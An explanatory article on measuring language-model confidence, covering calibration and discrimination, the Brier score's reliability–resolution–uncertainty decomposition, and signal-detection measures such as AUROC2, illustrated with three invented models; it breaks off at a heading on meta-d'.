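# Calibration and discrimination in measuring whether AI models know their limits

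## What does it mean for a model to know its limits?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions by producing text. Their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones, so the wording gives readers little help in telling them apart. Researchers therefore attach a number to each answer, called its confidence, which is meant to track the chance that the answer is correct. A model "knows its limits", in the sense that researchers can measure, to the extent that this number is informative.

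Psychologists study the same ability in people under the name metacognition. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe it as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. Some of the studies they review conclude that models fail to recognise gaps in their knowledge, while others find that models can separate problems they will solve from problems they will get wrong. Steyvers and Peters attribute part of this conflict to the variety of methods used. Another complication is that a confidence number can be informative in two different ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

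### The data

Nearly all work in this field starts with a researcher asking a model questions with known answers and listing, for each one, the model's confidence and whether its answer was right. One row might read "80%, right" and the next "95%, wrong". The share of right answers in the list is the model's base accuracy.

Weather forecasters use the same kind of list, with the forecast chance of rain in one column and the actual weather in the other. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, based their whole account of forecast quality on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which is how often each forecast value occurs with each outcome. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from the equivalent table for human subjects, which sorts answers by high or low confidence and by whether they were correct. Some measures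 need more information, such as meta-d', which also requires a record of which of two options was the right one.

The list has to be fairly long because we can learn almost nothing from a single row. If a model gives 70% and the answer is wrong, the 70% may still have been sensible. One overall self-rating can't replace the rows either. Fleming and Lau point out that when people rate their own memory once, on a scale of 1 to 10, a mismatch with their test results could come from a general reluctance to give low ratings or from a failure to recognize their own errors, and no analysis of that one rating can separate the two.

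Psychologists call answering a question the type 1 task. Judging whether one's own answer is right is the type 2 task, a label that Fleming and Lau trace to a 1959 paper by Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner. A model can be very good at answering questions and still be very bad at judging its answers. In one experiment in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), a model decides whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative sentiment (type 1) and then rates how likely that decision is to be correct (type 2).

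### Where the confidence comes from

We can ask a language model how sure it is, as we would a person, but there are also other ways to estimate its confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods and sorts them into three families.

**Token probabilities.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter the model chose. Longer answers are harder to score. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalises long answers, so researchers often correct for length. Even then, the result measures how likely that exact wording was, although the same fact could have been put in several other ways. P(True), a method from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, avoids some of these problems.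 After the model answers, researchers ask it in a separate question whether that answer is true, and they use the probability it gives to "true" as its confidence.

A prompt can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, such as "73%". This needs no access to the model's internal probabilities. Models also hedge with words such as "probably", which researchers can convert into numbers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats hedges as a fourth signal of confidence and compares them with the other three on 1,000 questions per language.

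One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. Most models generate text partly at random, so the answers can differ. If eight of ten attempts give the same answer, the model's confidence in that answer is 80%. This method requires ten runs instead of one, and a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers count as the same. Steyvers and Peters note that it resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

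Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that different ways of eliciting confidence do not measure the same thing, and the comparisons so far support this. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that one group found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probabilities better on less common questions, and a third preferred agreement among samples to stated confidence. The paper itself found that which method does best can change with how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same.

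### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. A model is perfectly calibrated if 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are right, and the same match holds at every other confidence level. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower.

Strict calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level, but some authors use a looser standard and compare only the averages. In *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, for example, a participant who expects to get 75% of the items right, and does, counts as calibrated. A model can meet the looser standard even when its confidence reports are very inaccurate. Suppose it gives 90% confidence on 50 answers, of which 25 are right, and 50% on another 50, of which 45 are right. Its average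 confidence and overall accuracy are both 70%, yet its confidence is off by 40 percentage points at each level, and it is less accurate on the answers it is more confident about.

Discrimination is how consistently a model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Adding five points to every score, or halving them all, would leave discrimination unchanged but make a well-calibrated model miscalibrated.

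### Three invented models

Three made-up models show how far calibration and discrimination can vary independently. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 70 right, so they are equally good at the type 1 task and differ only in the confidence they assign to their answers.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy at that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
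| B | 99% | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| B | 98% | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| C | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer 70% confidence and 70% of its answers are right. But it has no discrimination, since its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Its confidence therefore can't help anyone identify the 30 wrong answers. A weather forecaster would be doing the same thing by looking up how often it rains in a town and giving that figure as the chance of rain every morning.

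Model B is the reverse. It gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, so its discrimination is perfect, and anyone who knew the pattern could find all 30 errors by looking for "98%". But its calibration is very poor, because its average confidence is 98.7% while its accuracy is 70%, and the answers it marks 98% are all wrong. Servajean and Servajean make the same point with an imaginary participant who gives 100% confidence to correct responses and 99% to incorrect ones.

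Model C is also perfectly calibrated at both of its confidence levels and, unlike Model A, it separates right answers from wrong ones to a useful, though incomplete, degree. It assigns 90% confidence to 54 of its 70 right answers (77%) but to only six of its 30 wrong answers (20%). It assigns 40% to the rest, including 16 right answers.

Neither property implies the other. Model A is calibrated but doesn't discriminate, and Model B is the reverse. But the two aren't fully independent. A perfectly calibrated model that uses more than one confidence level must discriminate at least a little, because its 90% answers are right more often than its 40% answers. Perfect calibration with zero discrimination is possible only for a model like A, which gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

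Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough answers whose outcomes are known, one can recalibrate a model by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence. For Model B, this changes 99% to 100% and 98% to 0%, and its calibration and discrimination are then both perfect. Model A's confidence stays at 70% for every answer, so recalibration does not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

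Real models usually fall short on both calibration and discrimination. Steyvers and Peters plot results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on multiple-choice questions. The model was overconfident. Its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Two traditions and their names

Two fields worked on this problem more or less separately long before language models existed. Meteorologists needed to grade forecasts such as "60% chance of rain". G. W. Brier proposed a squared-error score for them in 1950, and Allan Murphy later showed how to split it into parts that reflect calibration and resolution. Psychologists and engineers developed signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer can tell a faint signal from noise, and Clarke and colleagues extended it to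 observers' confidence in their own responses. Fleming and Lau remark that research on probability judgements, which uses the forecasters' scores, independently arrived at indices much like those in research on metacognition. The two fields' vocabularies never merged, though there was some borrowing. For example, the US National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* describes one of the forecasters' standard plots as a "signal detection curve".

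| Idea | In forecast verification | In psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Forecast probability | Confidence rating, type 2 judgement |
| Base accuracy | Observed frequency of the event, climatology | Task performance, type 1 performance |
| Calibration | Reliability, calibration, conditional bias | Metacognitive calibration, metacognitive bias, type 2 bias |
| Discrimination | Discrimination, resolution | Metacognitive sensitivity, type 2 sensitivity, metacognitive accuracy, resolution, sometimes "reliability" |

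The most confusing term is "reliability". The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a widely used guide to these methods, defines it as the agreement between forecast values and observed values, which is calibration. Fleming and Lau list it as another name for metacognitive sensitivity, which is discrimination. The statement "the model's confidence is reliable" can therefore be true of Model A under one definition and false under the other.

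The terms "resolution" and "discrimination" are confusing in a subtler way. Forecasters treat them as two views of one relationship, and the Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* loosely calls discrimination the inverse of resolution. Resolution is how much outcomes differ when forecasts differ, as when Model C's answers marked 90% and 40% turned out right at very different rates. To measure discrimination, forecasters group the answers by outcome and compare the forecasts, as in the comparison of 77% with 20% above. But some psychologists define discrimination as average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on incorrect ones, as *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* does. By that definition, Model B scores 1 point and Model C about 29, even though Model B never ranks a wrong answer above a right one and Model C sometimes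 does. This is because the difference in averages depends on how widely a model spreads its confidence ratings, which is partly a matter of calibration.

### What "knowing" does and does not claim

In this literature, "a model knows its limits" means that its confidence signal carries usable information about whether its answers are right. The phrase implies nothing about inner experience.

Even in people, discrimination and conscious experience do not always go together. Fleming and Lau imagine a subject who hallucinates a target in a visual test. The subject is vividly aware of something and very confident, but wrong, so the measured discrimination is poor. They also describe patients with a form of blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they report not seeing. These patients get a hunch that something is there, which can lift their discrimination above chance without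 any visual experience that they acknowledge. A discrimination score measures a subject's judgments against the outside world, so it cannot show what, if anything, the subject was experiencing.

The same reasoning applies to models. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) hold that metacognition does not necessarily require consciousness and can operate functionally in a language model. They also report the sceptical view that what looks like metacognition is a by-product of patterns in the training data. That dispute is about what produces the confidence signal, and the list of confidences and outcomes is enough to test whether the signal helps to sort right answers from wrong ones.

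Any assessment of whether a model knows its limits depends on how its confidence is measured. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence taken from token probabilities tends to discriminate better than confidence the model states when prompted, so a model can have information about its own errors that its stated percentage doesn't reflect.

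## How is a probability score split into reliability and resolution?

Forecasters usually grade a list of confidences against the outcomes with a single number. The best-known such number, the Brier score, combines calibration with how informative the confidence is, but a few lines of algebra separate the two.

### The Brier score

Write each outcome as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

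$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, $y_i$ is its outcome and $N$ is the number of answers. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", which meant forecasting something they didn't believe because it would score better. To see why squared error works, suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The cost is $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and $p^2$ otherwise, so the expected cost is

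$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

Only the term $(p-q)^2$ depends on the report, and it is zero when $p=q$. An honest report therefore has a lower expected score than any other report. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggerated confidence. Suppose we averaged the absolute gap between confidence and outcome instead of the squared gap. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, honestly reporting 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% would give only 0.30. With squared error, the honest report has the lower average penalty, at 0.21 compared with 0.30.

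Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave double the modern figure. In his example it rained on three of ten occasions. On his original scale, a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale), while the ten forecasts actually issued scored 0.19.

### Murphy's three terms

Murphy's 1973 split applies to forecasts that take a limited set of values, like Model C's 90% and 40%. Let $n_k$ be the number of answers with confidence $P_k$, let $a_k$ be the share of those answers that are right, and let $\bar a$ be the base accuracy.

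At a single confidence level $P_k$, a share $a_k$ of the answers are correct and receive a penalty of $(1-P_k)^2$ each, while the rest receive $P_k^2$ each. The average penalty is the same sum as before with $a_k$ in place of $q$, so it equals $(P_k-a_k)^2+a_k(1-a_k)$.

Next, average over the levels, weighting each by its share of the answers:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-a_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

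The meteorologist F. Sanders had reached this point in 1963, according to Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, a review of these methods for psychologists.

The last step rewrites the second sum. The weighted average of $a_k$ is $\bar a$, and the weighted average of $a_k^2$ is $\bar a^2$ plus the variance of $a_k$ across levels. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ minus that variance, which gives

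$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero means perfect calibration. The resolution term, which lowers the score, is large when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. The uncertainty term depends only on base accuracy.

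### The three models scored

Models A, B and C all get 70 of 100 answers right, so each has an uncertainty term of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Model A gives every answer the same confidence, which matches its accuracy, so its reliability and resolution terms are both zero. Its score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21.

Model B's reliability term is 0.7 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.98 − 0)² = 0.288, and nearly all of it comes from the 30 wrong answers marked 98%. Its resolution term is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21, the highest possible value when 70% of answers are correct.

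For Model C, the reliability term is zero, and the resolution term is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.288 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.288 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Model B has a worse Brier score than Model A, but recalibration would bring Model B's score down to 0 and would not improve the other two. Anyone who chose a model by its raw Brier score would therefore reject Model B, whose confidence is potentially the most useful.

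Yates made the same argument with two imaginary market analysts. When Analyst A gives a stock a 20% chance of rising, it rises 20% of the time, and when A says 70%, it rises 70% of the time. When Analyst B says 20%, the stock always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. B's forecasts get probability scores of 0.64 and 0.49, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but Yates pointed out that an investor who knew the pattern could make a fortune. He thought psychologists had concentrated on calibration for largely "aesthetic" reasons, and that resolution reflects a much more fundamental skill.

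The analyst example also shows how resolution differs from discrimination. Analyst B's probabilities are in reverse order, but the resolution term is still at its maximum because the formula uses confidence levels only to group the forecasts. Similarly, the earlier model that was right more often at 50% confidence than at 90% has a resolution term of 0.04, although its discrimination is worse than chance.

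Yates had a reservation about applying this to factual questions. Someone with perfect resolution on a question like "Which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal?" would know exactly when their answer was wrong, and it is hard to see how they could know that without knowing the right answer. This is a fair objection when there are only two options, since Model B could switch its 98% answers and get everything right. The objection is weaker for open-ended questions, where a model can have good reason to doubt a name or a date without having a better one.

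### The terms as differences between scores

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert explains the three terms with almost no algebra, using the Brier scores of the confidences as issued, the recalibrated confidences, and a constant forecast equal to the base accuracy.

- Reliability is the issued score minus the recalibrated score.
- Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score.
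- Uncertainty is the base-rate score.

For Model B the three scores are 0.288, 0 and 0.21, and the terms in the table follow by subtraction. They add up to the issued score because everything else cancels, but we still have to prove that the differences equal Murphy's sums. For reliability, this follows from the average score at a single confidence level, $(P_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. Recalibration sets $P_k$ equal to $a_k$, which removes $(P_k-a_k)^2$ and leaves $a_k(1-a_k)$.

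This reading shows that the terms depend on the recalibration method. Siegert tried two methods on 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. The forecasts scored 0.139. Replacing them with the observed frequencies in five bins lowered the score to 0.116, and fitting a smooth logistic curve lowered it to 0.128. The reliability term was therefore 0.022 by the first method and 0.010 by the second, though with so few forecasts the bins probably fitted some noise.

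The reference forecast is also a choice, and Siegert thinks the overall average is often a poor one. Suppose all of Model C's 90% answers were about geography and all its 40% answers were about law. Anyone who knew the model's accuracy in each subject could predict whether its answers were right just as well without looking at its confidence. With those subject accuracies as the reference forecast, the model's resolution would be zero.

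A model scores better than the base-rate forecast only if its resolution term is larger than its reliability term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example in which a little overconfidence is enough to prevent this. An event has a chance of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster states the first five correctly but says 100% whenever the true chance is 55%. The reliability term is then 0.034 and the resolution term 0.029, so a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 30% would score better.

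### Comparing scores across different tasks

Brier scores from tests with different base rates are hard to compare because the uncertainty term differs. Yates describes two diagnosticians, one with a score of 0.13 and the other with 0.23. Of the first one's patients, 10% had the disease, which gives an uncertainty term of 0.09. Of the second one's, 45% did, which gives 0.2475. So the first diagnostician did worse than the base-rate forecast and the second did better, even though the first had the better Brier score.

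Real forecasts can also have the same Brier score but very different resolution. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, scored a statistical model's predictions for 384 Champions League matches. Its forecasts of home wins and its forecasts of draws both had a Brier score of 0.185. For home wins, the uncertainty term was 0.246 and the resolution term was 0.064, so the forecasts helped distinguish home wins from other results. For draws, the uncertainty term was 0.188 and the resolution term was only 0.004. The model could barely distinguish draws from other results, but its draw forecasts got the same score because draws are less common, which lowers the uncertainty term.

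A common remedy is to subtract the reliability term from the resolution term and divide by the uncertainty term. The result, called the skill score, was 25% for the home wins and 1% for the draws. It is 0% for Model A, −37% for Model B and 29% for Model C.

Yates attributes the uncertainty term to "nature", which is reasonable for rain or football. But when the event is a language model's own answer being right, base accuracy depends on the model. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and gives every answer 95% confidence scores 0.0475, much better than Model C, even though it cannot pick out its errors. A model that gets 5% right and gives every answer 5% confidence gets the same score.

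### Other proper scores

The split also works for proper scores other than squared error. DeGroot and Fienberg derived a similar one in 1982 for any proper score with two outcomes, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to any finite number of outcomes.

Let $s(p,q)$ be the expected score of a report $p$ when the true chance is $q$. Bröcker defines two quantities from it. The divergence $d(p,q)=s(p,q)-s(q,q)$ is the extra cost of reporting $p$ instead of the truth, and a score is proper if this is never negative. The entropy $e(q)=s(q,q)$ is the cost that remains even for an honest report. Then

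$$\text{Average score}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,d(P_k,a_k)-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,d(\bar a,a_k)+e(\bar a)$$

For the Brier score, $d(p,q)$ is $(p-q)^2$ and $e(q)$ is $q(1-q)$, which returns Murphy's formula. The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which costs $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. Its three terms are

$$\text{Reliability}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left[a_k\ln\frac{a_k}{P_k}+(1-a_k)\ln\frac{1-a_k}{1-P_k}\right]$$

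$$\text{Resolution}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left[a_k\ln\frac{a_k}{\bar a}+(1-a_k)\ln\frac{1-a_k}{1-\bar a}\right]$$

$$\text{Uncertainty}=-\bar a\ln\bar a-(1-\bar a)\ln(1-\bar a)$$

where $0\ln 0$ counts as 0. The resolution term here is the mutual information between confidence and correctness. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.611 = 0.611, Model B scores 1.181 − 0.611 + 0.611 = 1.181, and Model C scores 0 − 0.147 + 0.611 = 0.464. The order is the same as before, but Model B is now nearly twice as bad as Model A. Had it said 100% on even one of its wrong answers, its score would have been infinite. Yates preferred the Brier score for this reason.

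Different proper scores can rank two forecasters differently, but Bröcker identifies a case where they must agree about resolution. He calls one forecast "sufficient" for another if someone who had only the first could imitate the second by adding random noise. Model B is sufficient for Model C. Anyone with Model B's output knows which answers are right, so they could randomly pick 54 of the 70 right answers and six of the 30 wrong ones to mark "90%", and mark the rest "40%". The result would have the same statistics as Model C. Model B's resolution term is therefore at least as large as Model C's under every strictly proper score. Its total score can still be worse, because poor calibration can outweigh the extra information, as it does for Model B.

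### Two ways to factor the same table

To calculate Murphy's terms, we group answers by confidence and look at the outcomes in each group. The alternative is to group them by outcome and look at their confidence. Murphy and Winkler showed that these two approaches correspond to two factorisations of the same joint distribution of forecast and outcome.

Of Model C's answers, 54 in 100 have 90% confidence and are right. The calibration-refinement factorisation calculates this share by multiplying the share of answers with 90% confidence by the accuracy at that level (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54). The likelihood-base rate factorisation multiplies base accuracy by the share of right answers that have 90% confidence (0.7 × 0.771 = 0.54). Both factorisations reproduce the whole table, so neither loses information.

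The second factorisation gives its own split of the Brier score, which Foulley writes as the variance of the forecasts, minus a "discrimination" term, plus a bias term. The discrimination term is the variance between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that did not. For Model C the sum is 0.060 − 0.017 + 0.107 = 0.15. The name "discrimination" is unfortunate, because Model B's term is only 0.00002. Model B does badly on the difference in averages that some psychologists use for the same reason.

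### The covariance split

Yates's own decomposition drops the grouping by confidence level altogether, so it also works when every forecast is a different number. With $p$ for confidence and $y$ for outcome,

$$\text{Brier}=\text{Var}(y)+\text{Var}(p)-2\,\text{Cov}(p,y)+(\bar p-\bar a)^2$$

$\text{Var}(y)$ is again the uncertainty term. The last term compares average confidence with base accuracy, which is the looser standard of calibration. The covariance, which Yates regarded as central to forecasting skill, equals the uncertainty term multiplied by the difference between average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. For Model C, the sum is 0.21 + 0.06 − 0.12 + 0 = 0.15.

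Yates tried it on forecasts of 20 college basketball games by 38 people from two Michigan universities. Only nine scored better than a forecaster who always gave the actual rate of home wins. On average, their forecasts were just 7 percentage points higher for games the home team won than for games it lost. The forecasts varied about ten times as much as that difference required, so most of the variation was scatter unrelated to the results.

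The forecast variance is awkward to interpret. It adds to the score, so it would seem that forecasters should reduce it, but a forecaster with no variance has no covariance either. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, deals with this by regrouping the terms so that none can be negative and all must be zero for a perfect score:

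$$\text{Brier}=(\sigma_p-\sigma_y)^2+2\left(\sigma_p\sigma_y-\text{Cov}(p,y)\right)+(\bar p-\bar a)^2$$

Here $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of confidence and outcome.

| Model | Variance mismatch | Covariance deficit | Squared difference in averages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.206 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.288 |
| C | 0.046 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.150 |

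Model B's covariance deficit is zero because its confidence correlates perfectly with its outcomes, while Model A's is zero because its confidence doesn't vary. Model C is perfectly calibrated but still has a variance mismatch. The rearrangement shows clearly what a perfect forecast requires, but Murphy's terms are better for separating miscalibration from lack of information, although they need several answers at each confidence level.

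### Information lost on the way to the number

Murphy's split starts with the confidence number and can't show how much more informative that number might have been. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, go back a step, to the input from which a model produced it. Let $S$ be the stated confidence, $C$ the accuracy at that confidence, and $Q$ the true chance of being right given everything in the input. For the Brier score,

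$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{reliability}}+\underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}}+\underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all cases. The grouping term is large when cases with very different chances end up with the same confidence. Grouping and irreducible uncertainty together make up the recalibrated score.

In their example, half of all cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster says 50% for all of them. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss and 0.09 is irreducible. Model A could be in the same position. If it gets one kind of question right 90% of the time and another kind right 40% of the time, and it was asked 60 of the first and 40 of the second, then 0.06 of its 0.21 score would come from information it failed to use.

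Recalibration can't recover this loss, because it uses only the confidence number. In a simulation where Charpentier and Fernandes Machado knew $Q$, recalibration brought the reliability term close to zero and left the grouping term almost unchanged. Giving the model a second input variable reduced the grouping term substantially, and rounding the scores to coarse values increased it. Outside simulations $Q$ is unknown, so they suggest using a strong reference model in its place, and the accuracy of the measured grouping term then depends on that model. A language model's token probabilities often discriminate better than the percentage it states, which is probably a case of this loss.

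Combining several confidence signals can recover some information, though it may worsen calibration. In another of the paper's examples, two forecasters each say either 25% or 75%, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both say 25%, always happens when both say 75%, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875. Their average is miscalibrated, since the event never happens when the average is 25%, but it scores better, at 0.156, because its resolution term is twice as large.

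Recalibration can also make predictions worse when data are limited. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated two models that predict credit risk, using one part of a German dataset to fit the correction and another to test it. The logarithmic score of a logistic regression improved from 0.73 to 0.55, but that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, worsened from 0.52 to 0.63. Model B's fall from 0.288 to 0 is a best case because the calculation uses the same 100 answers to fit and test the correction.

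## How does signal detection theory measure confidence?

Researchers can calculate the Brier score and its parts from a list of confidences and outcomes alone. Signal detection theory adds a model of how the observer arrived at each answer, which researchers can use to work out how informative the confidence could have been. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* calls it the primary model for experiments on the senses. Its main attraction there is that it separately estimates how well an observer can tell two cases apart and how inclined the observer is to say "yes".

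### Two bell curves

In a sentiment task, an observer decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. Signal detection theory assumes that each sentence produces internal evidence $x$, a single number that tends to be higher for positive sentences. The evidence is noisy, so its values for negative and positive sentences form two overlapping distributions. In the standard version, both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The distance between their centres is $d'$. Zero lies midway between them, so the centres are at $-d'/2$ for negative sentences and $d'/2$ for positive ones.

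The observer answers "positive" whenever $x$ is above a threshold $c$, called the criterion. A criterion of zero favours neither answer, and a higher criterion makes "positive" answers rarer.

We can't see $x$, but we can infer d' and $c$ from the answers. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the observer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that the observer calls positive. Each is the area under one of the curves to the right of $c$:

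$$\text{hits}=1-\Phi(c-d'/2)\qquad \text{false alarms}=1-\Phi(c+d'/2)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a point. Writing $z$ for its inverse and solving the two equations gives

$$d'=z(\text{hits})-z(\text{false alarms})\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(\text{hits})+z(\text{false alarms})\right]$$

Suppose the hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.30. Then $z(0.80)=0.84$ and $z(0.30)=-0.52$, so d' is about 1.37 and $c$ is about −0.16. This observer leans slightly towards answering "positive", and gets 75% right if the two kinds of sentence are equally common.

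If the same observer became more cautious and used a criterion of 0.5, the hit rate would drop to 0.57 and the false-alarm rate to 0.12. Accuracy would fall to 73%, but d' would still be 1.37. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A larger d' increases the area under the curve, while changing the criterion only moves the observer along it.

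Language models also shift their criterion when the stakes change. Servajean and Servajean told models in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was, so the model avoided the risky answer in both cases.

### The type 2 ROC curve

The type 2 task has its own hits and false alarms. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers that get high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do. If the confidence scale has more than two levels, we choose a cut-off, count everything at or above it as "high", and repeat with every other cut-off. Each one gives a point on the type 2 ROC curve. Model C from the earlier example, which uses only 90% and 40%, has a curve with one point between its two ends:

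| Levels counted as "high" | Type 2 false-alarm rate | Type 2 hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 6/30 = 0.2 | 54/70 = 0.771 |
| 90% and 40% | 1 | 1 |

AUROC2 is the area under this curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives a triangle with an area of 0.2 × 0.771 / 2 = 0.077 and a trapezium with an area of 0.8 × (0.771 + 1) / 2 = 0.709, for a total of 0.786.

We get the same number by comparing answers in pairs. Model C has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them. Another 708 pairs are tied and count as half. The result is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 = 0.786, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

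Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so its curve is a diagonal line and its AUROC2 is 0.5. A 99% cut-off includes all of Model B's right answers and none of its wrong ones, so its AUROC2 is 1. The model that was right more often at 50% confidence than at 90% has an AUROC2 of 0.26, well below chance.

### Why easier questions raise AUROC2

A higher AUROC2 doesn't always mean better self-monitoring. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses on every question of a two-choice test. Half the answers will be right by luck, and the person has no way to tell them from the wrong ones, so AUROC2 must be 0.5 however good the person is at introspection.

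We can use the two bell curves to work out what happens between pure guessing and perfect performance if we assume that an observer's confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the criterion, and that no information is lost between answering and rating. Wrong answers come from the tail of a curve that crosses the criterion. As the curves move apart, less of the tail crosses, and the evidence for wrong answers lies closer to the criterion on average, while the evidence for right answers lies further away. The table below gives the results for an observer with a criterion of zero and a very fine confidence scale.

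| d' | Accuracy | Average distance from criterion, right answers | Average distance, wrong answers | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

All three rows describe an observer who uses the available evidence perfectly, so AUROC2 rises from 0.66 to 0.90 only because the questions get easier. Servajean and Servajean tested three language models on three tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC2 and d', so this is a practical problem for anyone who compares models with different accuracy.

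The formula for d' assumes two normal distributions with equal spread, so it does not suit type 2 hit and false-alarm rates, though researchers have applied it to them. The evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers each consist of parts of normal distributions cut off at the criterion. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, derived the type 2 rates from the standard model and showed that the resulting "type 2 d'" depends on where the observer places the thresholds for answering and for high confidence.

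### What meta-d' is and how to fit it

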